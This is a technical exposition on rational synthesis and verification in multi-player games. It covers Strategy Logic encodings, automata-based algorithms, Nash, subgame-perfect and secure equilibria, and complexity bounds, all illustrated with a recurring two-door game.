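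Rational synthesis is the task of computing such strategies. Its input is an LTL specification for the system, an LTL goal for each of the other players, and a criterion for rational behaviour, such as Nash equilibrium. The original setting has no game graph, and each player sets the Boolean variables it controls in every round. Fisman and colleagues note that their method also works on a given graph, such as the two-door game's.

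### The cooperative and the non-cooperative version

Player 1 is the system, with specification φ₁, and players 2 to n have goals φ₂ to φₙ. The system commits to its strategy, so only the other players need a reason to keep to theirs. A strategy profile is a fixed equilibrium if no player from 2 to n can turn a loss into a win by changing only its own strategy.

In the version that Fisman and colleagues introduced, the output is a whole profile, which must be a fixed equilibrium whose run satisfies φ₁. The system proposes this profile to the other players, who have no incentive to deviate from it. Fisman and colleagues compare the profile to a published technical standard. Programmers who implement a standard tend to assume that other programs follow it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, none of them gains by departing from it.

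Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016), in *Synthesis with rational environments*, call this version cooperative and add a stricter one, in which the output is a strategy for the system only. The specification must hold in every fixed equilibrium that contains this strategy. If E means that the strategies σ₁ to σₙ form a fixed equilibrium, and φ₁ refers to the run they produce, the two problems are:

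- cooperative: ∃σ₁ ∃σ₂ … ∃σₙ (E ∧ φ₁)
- non-cooperative: ∃σ₁ ∀σ₂ … ∀σₙ (E → φ₁)

Without "E →", the second line would be ordinary synthesis against hostile opponents, so a strategy that wins against them also solves the non-cooperative version.

The implication is true whenever E is false. If the other players are playing heads or tails against each other, for example, they have no pure equilibrium, so any system strategy "solves" the non-cooperative version, even if the specification is impossible to satisfy. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*, prevent this by also requiring that at least one fixed equilibrium contain the system's strategy. Every non-cooperative solution then also gives a cooperative one.

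### The two-door game with player 1 as the system

Let player 1's specification be F b, and suppose that player 1 always pushes. If a run stays at s0 forever, player 2 loses, and if it stays at s1 forever, player 3 loses. In either case the losing player could have won by pushing, so the profile is not a fixed equilibrium. Every fixed equilibrium therefore reaches b. At least one exists, since nobody can gain by deviating when everyone always pushes. Always pushing therefore solves both versions, although player 1 cannot force b alone.

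The result depends on player 1 being committed to its strategy. If player 1 could deviate too, the profile in which all three wait forever would be a Nash equilibrium, because no single player can open the first door.

The goals of the other players now make a difference, unlike in ATL*:

- If player 3 is indifferent, meaning that every run satisfies player 3's goal, the cooperative version still succeeds. The system suggests that everyone push, and player 3 has nothing to gain by refusing. The non-cooperative version fails. Whatever player 1 does, there is a fixed equilibrium in which player 3 never pushes and player 2 does the best they can.
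- If player 3's goal is G ¬b, both versions fail. Player 3 loses on any run that reaches b, and could have won by never pushing.
- If instead player 2's goal is G ¬b, both versions fail for the same reason, with player 2 blocking the first door.

An indifferent player need not be a problem if the system can suggest a strategy to that player. Kupferman and Shenwald let the system suggest strategies to some players, but it must account for every equilibrium among the rest. In the two-door game with an indifferent player 3, the system only needs to suggest that player 3 push. Player 2 needs no suggestion, because player 2's own goal is reason enough to open the first door. A later version of their paper, *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (2024), adds hostile players.

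The non-cooperative version can also have equilibria that defeat the system's goal when no player is indifferent. In an example by Kupferman and colleagues, a server decides in each round which of two clients may download, and a client may download only if the other one uploaded in the previous round. The server wants both clients to upload infinitely often, and each client wants to download infinitely often. In the cooperative version, the server can suggest that both clients upload at first and then copy each other. But if the server allows every download that the rule permits, there is another fixed equilibrium in which neither client ever uploads, because a client who starts uploading alone helps only the other one.

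The non-cooperative version has a solution here under the formulas Kupferman and colleagues give, although they conclude that it has none. Their conclusion is correct if the server is physically unable to break the download rule, but their formulas make the rule part of the server's specification, which has to hold only in equilibrium. The server can therefore let both clients download as long as both upload in every round. The first time either fails to upload, the server permanently bars whoever failed from downloading, and lets a client who did upload download forever. Uploading in every round is then a winning strategy for each client, whatever the other does, and a client who is the first to stop loses. Both clients therefore upload forever in every fixed equilibrium, and the server never has to break the rule.

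### Writing the problem in Strategy Logic

To check for an equilibrium, we have to compare two runs in which most players use the same strategies. ATL* has no means of doing this, because ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ does not name the strategies it introduces, so a formula cannot use them a second time. Strategy Logic (SL) gives strategies names. In the form that Kupferman and colleagues use, it adds three constructs to LTL:

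| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ | there is a strategy x for which φ is true |
| xφ | φ is true for every strategy x |
| (i, x)φ | φ is true when player i uses strategy x |

SL includes all of ATL*, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. For example, the ATL formula ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F b becomes

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨z⟩⟩y (1,x)(2,y)(3,z) F b

A profile x₁, …, xₙ is a Nash equilibrium if the following formula is true for every player i:

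y ( (1,x₁)…(i,y)…(n,xₙ) φᵢ → (1,x₁)…(i,xᵢ)…(n,xₙ) φᵢ )

On the left of the arrow, player i has switched to y while everyone else has stayed put. The formula means that if player i wins after some such switch, then player i already wins without it. For a fixed equilibrium, we leave out the condition for the system. In the two-door game, this gives the formula E:

y ( (1,x₁)(2,y)(3,x₃) F a → (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,x₃) F a )
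∧ y ( (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,y) F b → (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,x₃) F b )

The two versions of rational synthesis are then

- cooperative: ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩⟨⟨x₃⟩⟩ ( E ∧ (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,x₃) F b )
- non-cooperative: ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩x₂x₃ ( E → (1,x₁)(2,x₂)(3,x₃) F b )

An algorithm that checks SL formulas can therefore solve both versions and return finite-state machines for the strategies that the formula requires to exist. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) expresses them both in an extension of SL for players who observe only part of the state.

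### From the formula to strategies

Fisman and colleagues solved the cooperative version with automata that read infinite trees instead of runs. Their construction has four steps:

1. Write the problem as a formula with quantifiers over strategies, much like the ones above.
2. Represent a profile as an infinite tree. Each node is a history, and its label is the joint action that the profile prescribes after that history. If we start at the root and always follow the labels, we get the run that the profile produces. The remaining branches show what the players would do after a deviation.
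3. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the trees whose profiles satisfy the formula. For an LTL goal, the automaton follows the branch that the strategies produce and checks the goal there. Standard operations on automata deal with "and", "or" and "not". For "there is a strategy x", the new automaton disregards the part of the labels that describes x, and accepts a tree if the old automaton would accept it with that part filled in suitably.
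4. Test whether the automaton accepts any tree at all. If it accepts none, the problem has no solution. Otherwise the test yields an accepted tree that a finite machine can generate, and the strategies can be read from its labels.

For the two-door game, the automaton rejects a tree whose labels are all "player 1 pushes, player 2 waits, player 3 pushes". The labelled run stays at s0, but changing player 2's part of the labels to "push" gives a branch that moves to s1, where a is true. Player 2 therefore has a profitable deviation.

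For the non-cooperative version, Kupferman and Shenwald build the automaton directly, without going through SL. The automaton reads trees that contain the system's strategy and a certificate showing which players would deviate from runs that violate the specification, and how. It only has to check the certificate. One deviating player is enough to rule out a run in a turn-based game, but in a concurrent game the certificate may have to refer to a set of players, and it also has to show that an equilibrium exists.

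### Turning the problem into a zero-sum game

Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard (2017), in *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games*, solve the non-cooperative version with a game between Eve and Adam. Eve defends a strategy for the system, while Adam controls the other players and looks for an equilibrium in which the system fails. In this model, players can see each other's past actions.

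The reduction uses what the paper calls a good deviation. With the system's strategy kept fixed, a run has a good deviation if some player loses on it but could at some point have switched to a strategy that wins no matter what the remaining players do afterwards. Such a run cannot be the result of a fixed equilibrium, since no threat by the others would deter that player. Eve therefore has to make sure that every run either satisfies the specification or has a good deviation.

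The game keeps track of the current state and two sets of players. The set W contains players who have deviated and are now following a strategy that, according to Eve, wins. The set D contains players for whom Eve proposed a deviation that Adam declined, and players who have since left the strategy Eve gave them. Each round has four moves:

1. Eve chooses the system's action and the next actions for the players in W.
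2. Adam chooses a provisional action for each of the other players.
3. Eve sees these choices and may propose a different action for any player who is in neither set.
4. Adam makes the final choice of actions. If he stands by his provisional choices, the players for whom Eve proposed something else join D. If he adopts the proposal for one of them and changes nothing else, that player joins W.

Eve wins if every player who stays in W achieves their goal and either the system's specification holds or some player in D loses. The first condition tests whether her proposed deviations work. The second means that whenever the specification fails, some player passed up a profitable deviation.

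In the two-door game, Eve has player 1 always push. If Adam makes player 2 wait at s0, Eve proposes that player 2 push instead. If Adam declines and keeps player 2 waiting forever, player 2 is in D and loses, so Eve wins. If Adam accepts, player 2 joins W and the play reaches s1, where player 2's goal is satisfied. Eve then makes the same proposal for player 3. But if player 3 is indifferent, Adam can keep player 3 waiting at s1. Then nobody in D loses and player 1 never reaches b, so Adam wins.

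When Eve has a winning strategy, the system's part of it solves the non-cooperative problem. Condurache and colleagues also state the converse, that Eve wins whenever a solution exists, but this fails for some concurrent games. Suppose player 2 can either stay out and lose, or enter a single round in which players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails. Player 2 and the system want the choices to match, and player 3 is indifferent. Every fixed equilibrium ends with a match, because player 3's strategy prescribes one side and player 2 can always switch to entering and choosing that side. Eve still loses, even though the system achieves its goal in every fixed equilibrium, because the run in which player 2 stays out has no good deviation. No strategy of player 2 produces a match against *every* strategy of player 3. This problem does not arise in turn-based games, because if a player cannot force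 a goal, the opponents can prevent it.

### Equilibria without empty threats

In the non-cooperative version with Nash equilibria, the system must also cope with equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. If we change player 2's goal in the two-door game from F a to F b, the non-cooperative version now fails, even though all three players want the same thing. It fails because the profile in which players 2 and 3 never push is a fixed equilibrium whatever player 1 does. Player 2 gains nothing by opening the first door, because player 3 would then wait at the second. Player 3 gains nothing by changing strategy, because the play never gets to the second door.

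Subgame-perfect equilibria avoid this problem. If player 1 always pushes and the play reaches s1, player 3 can get to b by pushing, so waiting there forever is not a best reply. Player 2 can therefore rely on player 3 to push eventually, and would gain by opening the first door if the play otherwise stayed at s0. So every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 1 always pushes reaches b.

To express this condition, Fisman and colleagues added variables for histories to an early form of SL that lacked them. Their formula requires that after every history h, no player other than the system can gain by switching strategy. Each goal still refers to the whole run, including h, so if player 2's goal is F a and h has already visited a, player 2 has won and has no reason to deviate.

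*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for the non-cooperative version in turn-based games. The ω-regular goals are those that parity automata can recognise, which include all LTL goals. In these games, every system strategy has at least one subgame-perfect response, so the requirement cannot hold merely because there are no equilibria.

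The game between Eve and Adam is not enough here, because it lets the remaining players punish a deviation by any means. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the punishers have to act in their own interest too, and so does everyone after any further deviation. The new construction has three participants:

- Prover 1 makes the system's moves.
- Challenger proposes a move whenever it is another player's turn, and predicts which players will win. Challenger is trying to exhibit an equilibrium in which the system fails.
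- Prover 2 either accepts each proposal or replaces it with a different move by the same player. After a replacement, Challenger has to make a new prediction, under which the deviation did not pay.

When player 1 always pushes, only one other player's action matters at each door, so we can try this out on the two-door game in which everyone wants b. Challenger proposes that player 2 wait forever and predicts that everyone loses. Prover 2 makes player 2 push instead. Challenger must now predict that player 2 still loses, so it has to make player 3 wait at s1. Prover 2 then makes player 3 push, and the play reaches b. Player 3 has gained by deviating, so Challenger's proposal was not an equilibrium.

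The provers have the same aim, but the algorithm cannot merge them into one because the system's strategy may depend only on the history of the actual game. If Prover 1 could also see Challenger's proposals and predictions, the system could use them to behave differently after the same history. The algorithm therefore hides this information from Prover 1. It then transforms the three-player game into a two-player game in which one player still has limited information, and transforms that game into an ordinary parity game. For a fixed number of players, the procedure takes exponential time.

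### Will the players follow the equilibrium?

Bruyère describes a Nash equilibrium as a contract that nobody wants to break if the others keep it. But the players may not adopt the contract in the first place. Kupferman and colleagues object that a rational player might prefer another strategy that is just as good, and that the system may have no way to suggest a strategy to the players. They also point out that with all-or-nothing goals, a player who loses in the suggested equilibrium has no incentive to follow any particular strategy. *Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024), which studies players who may randomise, likewise reserves the cooperative version for cases where the system can suggest a strategy profile.

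The non-cooperative version needs no suggestion, but it still assumes that the players reach some equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose left or right, once, and both win if they choose the same side. The system's goal is also that they choose the same side. They do so in every equilibrium, so the non-cooperative version succeeds without the system doing anything. Yet two players who cannot communicate may easily choose different sides, each expecting a different equilibrium. Kupferman and Shenwald similarly note that players who repeatedly switch to their best reply may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists.

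Dominant strategies avoid the difficulty because they do not depend on what a player expects the others to do. Fisman and colleagues call a player's strategy dominant if it wins whenever some other strategy would have won against the same opponents. In the original two-door game, once player 1 commits to always pushing, always pushing is dominant for both player 2 and player 3. Player 1 can therefore rely on their rationality without assuming that they coordinate. However, many games have no dominant strategies.

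Synthesis can also become undecidable when the strategy must cover every equilibrium. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) studies a more general setting, in which an automaton defines each player's preferences by comparing two runs. The cooperative version is decidable in this setting, but the non-cooperative version is not.

Secure equilibria address the separate worry that players might harm others when doing so does not compromise their own goals. In a secure equilibrium, each player wants first to achieve their own goal and second to make the others fail, and no player can do better on these priorities by changing strategy alone. If every player also achieves their goal, the equilibrium is called a winning secure equilibrium. In the original two-door game, the profile in which everyone always pushes is a winning secure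 equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 can stop player 1 only by giving up their own goals. If player 3 is indifferent, the profile is no longer a winning secure equilibrium, because player 3 can keep the second door shut without compromising their own goal.

Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, observe that a secure equilibrium is still a single strategy profile, and often a brittle one. In their example, two players move around a graph, and each wants to visit their own target state infinitely often. Each player also controls one edge into a dead end where both lose. In one secure equilibrium, the players follow a route that satisfies both, and each responds to any departure from it by moving to the dead end, so even a single harmless detour makes both lose.

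Nayak and Schmuck replace the profile with a new specification for each player. In the example, each player must never take their own edge to the dead end, and must achieve their goal if the other player never takes theirs. The players can then choose their strategies independently, without a common route or punishments. A player can spoil the other's goal only by entering the dead end, which also spoils their own.

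They call a set of new specifications a most general winning secure equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

- The new specifications together allow exactly the runs that satisfy all the original goals.
- Each player can satisfy their new specification alone, whatever the others do.
- Any combination of strategies that do so is a winning secure equilibrium.

To find one, Nayak and Schmuck's algorithm first computes a restriction for each player. The player must be able to keep to it alone, it must allow every run that satisfies all the players' goals, and it must leave the others able to achieve all the goals by cooperating. The algorithm then recomputes each restriction, taking the other players' restrictions into account, and repeats this step, possibly forever. For parity goals, they also give an exponential-time algorithm that always stops but can miss solutions.

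This approach suits a designer who builds all the components and can make each one meet its new specification. Nayak and Schmuck use rationality only to find good specifications, and the finished components do not have to be rational. If somebody else built the other players, the designer cannot impose specifications on them and still has to rely on their goals.

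## How hard are rational synthesis and rational verification?

Once the other players have goals of their own, a designer may want to answer any of four questions:

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Synthesis | Is there a system strategy that solves the cooperative or the non-cooperative version? |
| Strategy verification | Does the specification hold in every fixed equilibrium that contains a given system strategy? |
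| E-Nash | Does some Nash equilibrium satisfy a given property? |
| A-Nash | Do all Nash equilibria satisfy it? |

E-Nash and A-Nash treat all players alike, so no player is committed to a strategy. In the two-door game with the property F b, the answer to E-Nash is yes, because the profile in which everyone always pushes is a Nash equilibrium. The answer to A-Nash is no, because the profile in which everyone waits forever is also a Nash equilibrium. If player 1 is the system and always pushes, strategy verification succeeds, since every fixed equilibrium then reaches b.

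The term "rational verification" can refer to any of the last three tasks, which Brice shows are closely related. To verify a strategy, we can build the product of the game and the machine that carries out the strategy. Player 1 has no choices left in this product, so the product's Nash equilibria are the fixed equilibria of the original game, and strategy verification becomes A-Nash. If the machine leaves some choices open, Brice adds a player called Demon, who makes those choices and is indifferent to the outcome. Conversely, A-Nash becomes strategy verification if we add a system player who has no choices and whose goal is the property. E-Nash and A-Nash also reduce to each other, because all equilibria satisfy φ exactly when none satisfies ¬φ.

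Adding a powerless system player also turns A-Nash into non-cooperative synthesis, so finding a strategy is at least as hard as checking one.

### A lower bound from ordinary synthesis

Checking that every run of a system satisfies an LTL formula takes polynomial space. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez et al., 2022) shows that the main problems of rational verification are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, even if the input lists every state of the system. Rational synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and a short reduction proves the lower bound for its non-cooperative version.

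Ordinary synthesis is the 2EXPTIME-hard problem of deciding whether player 1 can force ψ against a hostile player 2. We keep the same game, use ψ as the system's specification, and give player 2 the goal "true", which every run satisfies.

1. Player 2 always wins and so never has a reason to deviate. Every strategy profile is therefore a fixed equilibrium.
2. A non-cooperative solution has to achieve ψ in all of them, so ψ must hold whatever player 2 does.
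3. The non-cooperative solutions are therefore exactly the strategies that force ψ.

An algorithm for non-cooperative rational synthesis thus also solves ordinary synthesis. The proof works for subgame-perfect equilibria as well, since every profile is subgame-perfect if player 2 cannot lose.

Fisman and colleagues use the same reduction for the cooperative version, but it fails there. If the other players' goals are all "true", the system may propose any profile, so a cooperative solution exists exactly when some run satisfies ψ. In the two-door game, for example, F a would have a cooperative solution even though player 1 cannot force it.

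Their theorem is still correct because, as Kupferman and Shenwald note, the reduction works if player 2's goal is ¬ψ. In a fixed equilibrium that satisfies ψ, player 2 loses and cannot win by changing strategy, so player 1's strategy forces ψ. The same game has a Nash equilibrium satisfying ψ exactly when player 1 can force ψ, so E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-hard.

Strategy verification is easier if there is only one other player. Suppose player 2 has goal ψ₂ and faces a fixed machine. If some run against the machine satisfies ψ₂, player 2 wins in every fixed equilibrium, so we only need to check that every run satisfying ψ₂ also satisfies the specification. If no run satisfies ψ₂, the specification must hold on all runs. Both cases are ordinary model checking, which takes polynomial space. With two other players, however, one may try to force a formula that the other tries to prevent, so the problem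 contains ordinary synthesis.

### Where the exponentials come from

For the cooperative version, Kupferman and Shenwald go through every set W of players that contains the system, and look for a fixed equilibrium in which exactly the players in W win. As in the construction of Fisman and colleagues, a profile is an infinite tree whose labels prescribe the joint actions. Two kinds of automaton check the tree:

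- One automaton follows the run that the profile produces and checks that exactly the players in W achieve their goals. It reads a single branch and may guess, so its size is only exponential in the lengths of the formulas.
- For each player i outside W, another automaton follows every branch that player i can reach by deviating alone, and checks that player i loses on all of them. Its size is exponential in the length of player i's goal, but it has to send copies of itself down many branches at once.

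To find out whether any tree passes all the checks, the algorithm converts the second kind of automaton into one that does not need copies, which adds another exponential. This second exponential does not apply to the system's specification, because the specification only has to hold on one run. The running time is therefore doubly exponential in the goals of the other players, but only singly exponential in the specification. It is polynomial in the size of the game graph, because copies that read the same node of the tree have the same current game state.

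The cooperative version is therefore easier than ordinary synthesis if only the system's specification is long. Kupferman and Shenwald prove that it is still EXPTIME-hard when everything else has a fixed size. They also show that a long goal for player 2 is enough to make the problem 2EXPTIME-hard. In their proof, player 2 first chooses between two copies of a game in which player 1 may or may not be able to force ψ. The system's only goal is for player 2 to choose the first copy, while player 2's goal is to choose the second and violate ψ there. Player 2 accepts a proposal to enter the first copy only if player 1 can force ψ in the second. Deciding whether player 1 can do this is as hard as ordinary synthesis, although the system's specification is short.

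In the non-cooperative version, the specification must hold on many runs, and solving the problem takes time doubly exponential in the size of every player's goal. The problem is 2EXPTIME-hard in each goal separately.

The order of the quantifiers can add another exponential. The cooperative problem is to decide whether *there is* a profile such that *every* deviation fails. In the non-cooperative version, the question is whether *there is* a system strategy such that, for *every* response that violates the specification, *there is* a profitable deviation. Translating Strategy Logic to automata adds an exponential for each switch between "there is" and "every", on top of the one for LTL. The original paper on the non-cooperative version gave a bound of 2EXPTIME, but Kupferman and Shenwald point out that its algorithm takes triply exponential time.

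Their own algorithm avoids the last switch because it searches for the system's strategy and the certificate of profitable deviations together. In concurrent games, the certificate's label at each node must list deviations for every joint action of the other players, so there are exponentially many possible labels. Kupferman and Shenwald avoid the extra computation by spreading each label over a chain of nodes.

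For LTL goals and Nash equilibria, these results establish how the complexity depends on each formula, but not exactly how it depends on the number of players. The cooperative algorithm takes time exponential in the number of players because it tries every set W, while the known lower bound is PSPACE.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is larger for the non-cooperative version with subgame-perfect equilibria. Bruyère and colleagues present their algorithm as an improvement from triply to doubly exponential time, but the doubly exponential bound is for parity goals. The algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the graph, and LTL goals must first be translated, which can make the graph doubly exponential in size. The total for LTL is therefore again triply exponential, while the lower bound is 2EXPTIME.

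### Goals defined directly on the graph

The cost of translating LTL can hide the cost of rationality itself. Condurache, Filiot and colleagues (2016), in *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis*, therefore study goals that refer directly to the states of the game:

- Reachability means visiting a target state, and safety means never leaving a set of safe states.
- Büchi means visiting target states infinitely often, and co-Büchi means visiting certain states only finitely often.
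- Parity goals were defined earlier. A Muller goal is a Boolean formula about which states the run visits infinitely often.

The table shows the complexity of synthesis for these goals and for quantitative reachability, where the aim is to reach a target at the lowest possible cost. The number of players is part of the input. In the rows marked "Pareto", a single player with several targets replaces the other players. NEXPTIME is like NP but allows proofs of exponential length.

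| Rationality | Play | Goals | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | either | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Nash | turn-based | reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nash | turn-based | Büchi | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nash | turn-based | parity | NP-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| Nash | turn-based | Muller | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
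| Nash | turn-based | quantitative reachability | NP-complete | EXPTIME-hard, decidability open |
| Nash | concurrent | reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete* |
| Nash | concurrent | Büchi | in P | PSPACE-complete* |
| Nash | concurrent | parity | polynomial time with one batch of NP questions | in EXPTIME*, PSPACE-hard |
| Nash | concurrent | Muller | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME*, PSPACE-hard |
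| Subgame-perfect | either | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | in 3EXPTIME, 2EXPTIME-hard |
| Subgame-perfect | turn-based | parity | NP-complete | in 2EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| Pareto | turn-based | reachability | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Pareto | turn-based | quantitative reachability | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard, no general upper bound known |

The upper bounds with an asterisk are doubtful. Condurache and colleagues derive them from the game between Eve and Adam, which Eve can lose even when a solution exists, as in the earlier heads-or-tails example. Their algorithm then wrongly returns "no". The lower bounds are unaffected because they already hold for turn-based games.

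If the number of players is fixed, Condurache and colleagues give a polynomial-time bound for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals in concurrent games. This bound holds despite the flaw, because it also follows from Kupferman and Shenwald's result. Their algorithm is polynomial in the size of the graph, and each of these goals is an LTL formula of constant length, such as F p.

For reachability, then, the rise from P to PSPACE comes entirely from the number of players. The number of positions in the game between Eve and Adam grows exponentially with the number of players, because each position records which players have deviated and which have passed up a deviation. But each player's status can change at most twice during a play, so a search can explore one play at a time in polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

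Fixing the number of players helps less with parity goals. Brice reports that the non-cooperative version with Nash equilibria is then in PSPACE and is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. For subgame-perfect equilibria, Bruyère and colleagues prove an EXPTIME upper bound. Their algorithm for reachability goals also runs in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed.

### What a stricter equilibrium costs

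With parity goals, cooperative rational synthesis is in the same complexity class for subgame-perfect equilibria as for Nash equilibria. Brice shows that verification is coNP-complete for both. The match is surprising because a counterexample under subgame perfection must include punishments that are themselves rational. For Nash equilibria in turn-based games, a counterexample only needs a run that violates the specification and on which no losing player could have forced a win.

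Brice handles this by attaching to each state a requirement, the payoff that the state's owner insists on. With parity goals, the owner either insists on winning or doesn't. An update called negotiation replaces each requirement with the best payoff the owner can secure when the other players try to keep that payoff low, but only in ways that meet their own requirements. At the least fixed point of negotiation, the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the runs that meet the requirement of every state they visit.

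In the example of the two people who earn money only if both sign a document, once the first has signed, the second can secure the money by signing and therefore insists on it. The first can then count on the second to sign, and so insists on the money too. Only the run in which both sign meets both requirements. For parity goals, an algorithm can guess suitable requirements and a run that meets them, then check them using short certificates. Finding an equilibrium is therefore in NP, and verification is in coNP.

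The stricter equilibrium has a larger effect on non-cooperative synthesis, where it raises the upper bound for parity goals from EXPTIME to 2EXPTIME. Nobody has shown that this increase is necessary, since the known lower bound is PSPACE in both cases.

### Reaching a target cheaply

In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024) study turn-based games in which every edge has a non-negative weight for each player. A player's cost is the total weight up to the first visit to one of their targets, or infinity if they never reach one. The system's goal is to keep its cost at or below a threshold c, and the other players aim to minimize their own costs.

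One model of rationality assumes that the other players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Another assumes that these players cooperate and choose a Pareto-optimal run, which means that no other available run is better for one of them and at least as good for the rest.

In an example from their paper, every move costs 1, and three states offer a choice:

- At v0, player 2 moves to v1 or v2.
- At v1, the system moves to v2 or v3.
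- At v2, player 3 moves to v4 or v5.

The play stays at v3, v4 or v5 once it gets there. The system's targets are v3 and v4, player 2's are v3 and v5, and player 3's are v1 and v4. If the system's strategy is to move from v1 to v2, there are four possible runs:

| Run | System's cost | Player 2's cost | Player 3's cost | Nash outcome? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 v2 v4 | 2 | ∞ | 2 | yes | no |
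| v0 v2 v5 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | no | yes |
| v0 v1 v2 v4 | 3 | ∞ | 1 | yes | no |
| v0 v1 v2 v5 | ∞ | 3 | 1 | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 2, this strategy solves the cooperative version for Nash equilibria, because the first run is an equilibrium outcome. It does not solve the version for Pareto-optimal runs, because the system never reaches a target on either Pareto-optimal run. If the system moves from v1 to v3 instead, the only rational run in either model is v0 v1 v3, which has a cost of 2 for the system.

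For Nash equilibria, verification is coNP-complete with or without weights, but weights make the proof more difficult because counterexamples can be very long. Suppose another player can loop at a state at no cost to itself before moving to a shared target, and each loop costs the system 1. A run that costs the system more than c then has more than c steps, which is exponential in the number of digits of c. Bruyère and colleagues therefore describe such runs compactly with Parikh automata, which add counting to finite automata.

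Non-cooperative synthesis becomes much harder. With one other player it is NP-complete, which corrects the conference version's claim of PSPACE-hardness. With two other players it is EXPTIME-hard, and nobody knows whether it is decidable. If weights may be negative, it is undecidable.

Verification is harder for Pareto-optimal runs than for Nash equilibria. Confirming that a strategy is good requires showing that for *every* run that costs the system too much, *there is* another run that the environment prefers. This pattern defines the class Π₂ᴾ, which lies between coNP and PSPACE, and the problem is Π₂ᴾ-complete. If the system's machine leaves some choices open, verification becomes PSPACE-complete, whereas for Nash equilibria it stays coNP-complete. Non-cooperative synthesis is NEXPTIME-complete if all players have the same weights.

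### When no response is rational

Brice objects that, under the usual definition of rational verification, a strategy passes if there is no rational response to it, and calls this the "temptation of chaos". The problem cannot arise in turn-based games with LTL goals, because these always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it can arise when players maximise a long-run average.

Bruyère's game of stopping and cycling, from the first section, shows the problem once its outcomes have payoffs:

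| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at v2 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at v3 | 2 | 2 |
| The play cycles forever | 0 | 3 |

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 cannot plan to move on in every round from some point onwards, because player 2 would then keep returning, and player 1 would do better to stop. So player 1 must plan to stop in infinitely many rounds, in case the play gets that far. Between any two successive rounds of this kind, player 2 has to stop at v3, because otherwise player 1 would stop at v2 in the later one. But then player 1 would gain by moving on in the earlier round instead of stopping.

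If we now add a leader who has no choices and receives 0 on every run, then according to the definition, the leader's only strategy guarantees more than 1 against every subgame-perfect response, because there are no such responses.

Brice's remedy is to consider the responses that are as rational as possible. An ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile in which no player can ever gain more than ε by deviating, and the new definition uses the smallest ε for which one exists. In the example, this ε is 1. Both players can plan to stop at every opportunity, and player 1 could then gain only 1 by moving on. The leader still receives 0, so the strategy correctly fails the test.

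The strategy would also fail Kupferman and Shenwald's requirement that a fixed equilibrium exist. However, it would fail even if the leader only had to get more than −1, which the leader certainly does. Brice's definition gives the right answer in both cases.

For subgame-perfect equilibria in games with long-run averages, the new definition makes verification slightly harder. The original problem is coNP-complete, while the new one is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with queries to an NP solver. The algorithm finds the smallest ε by binary search, using a query at each step to check whether an ε-equilibrium exists. It then uses one more query to check whether any ε-equilibrium for that ε violates the specification.

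The remedy is cruder when players can only win or lose, because any gain is then 1. An ε below 1 changes nothing, and an ε of 1 admits every profile. If two of the other players are playing heads or tails, the new definition would require the specification to hold on every run, as if all the other players were hostile.

The problem is worse in synthesis, because an algorithm can look for strategies that leave the other players without a rational response. In one of Brice's examples, a leader with unlimited memory rewards another player for leaving a state as late as possible, but not for staying there forever. Whenever the player plans to leave, leaving later would be better, so no equilibrium exists. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones in this example, and in such games the problem disappears if the leader has to use a finite-state machine. For long-run average payoffs, it is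 not known whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable under either definition, even if the leader's memory is finite.

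## Which outcomes withstand deviations by whole groups?

In the two-door game, the profile in which nobody ever pushes is a Nash equilibrium, although all three players lose and would all win if they started pushing together. This is possible because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

*Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020) gives a two-player example in which every strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium rules out nothing there, even though both players would like both goals satisfied.

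### Strong Nash equilibrium

A strategy profile is a strong Nash equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. With yes-or-no goals, only coalitions of losers matter, because winners have nothing to gain. The profile in which nobody pushes is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because all three players lose and could all win by pushing.

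In the halfway profile, players 1 and 2 push at the first door, but players 1 and 3 never push at the second. The run is s0 s1 s1 and so on, so player 2 wins and players 1 and 3 lose. Neither loser can open the second door alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong one, because players 1 and 3 could both win by pushing together at s1. In the two-door game, the strong Nash equilibria are exactly the profiles that reach b.

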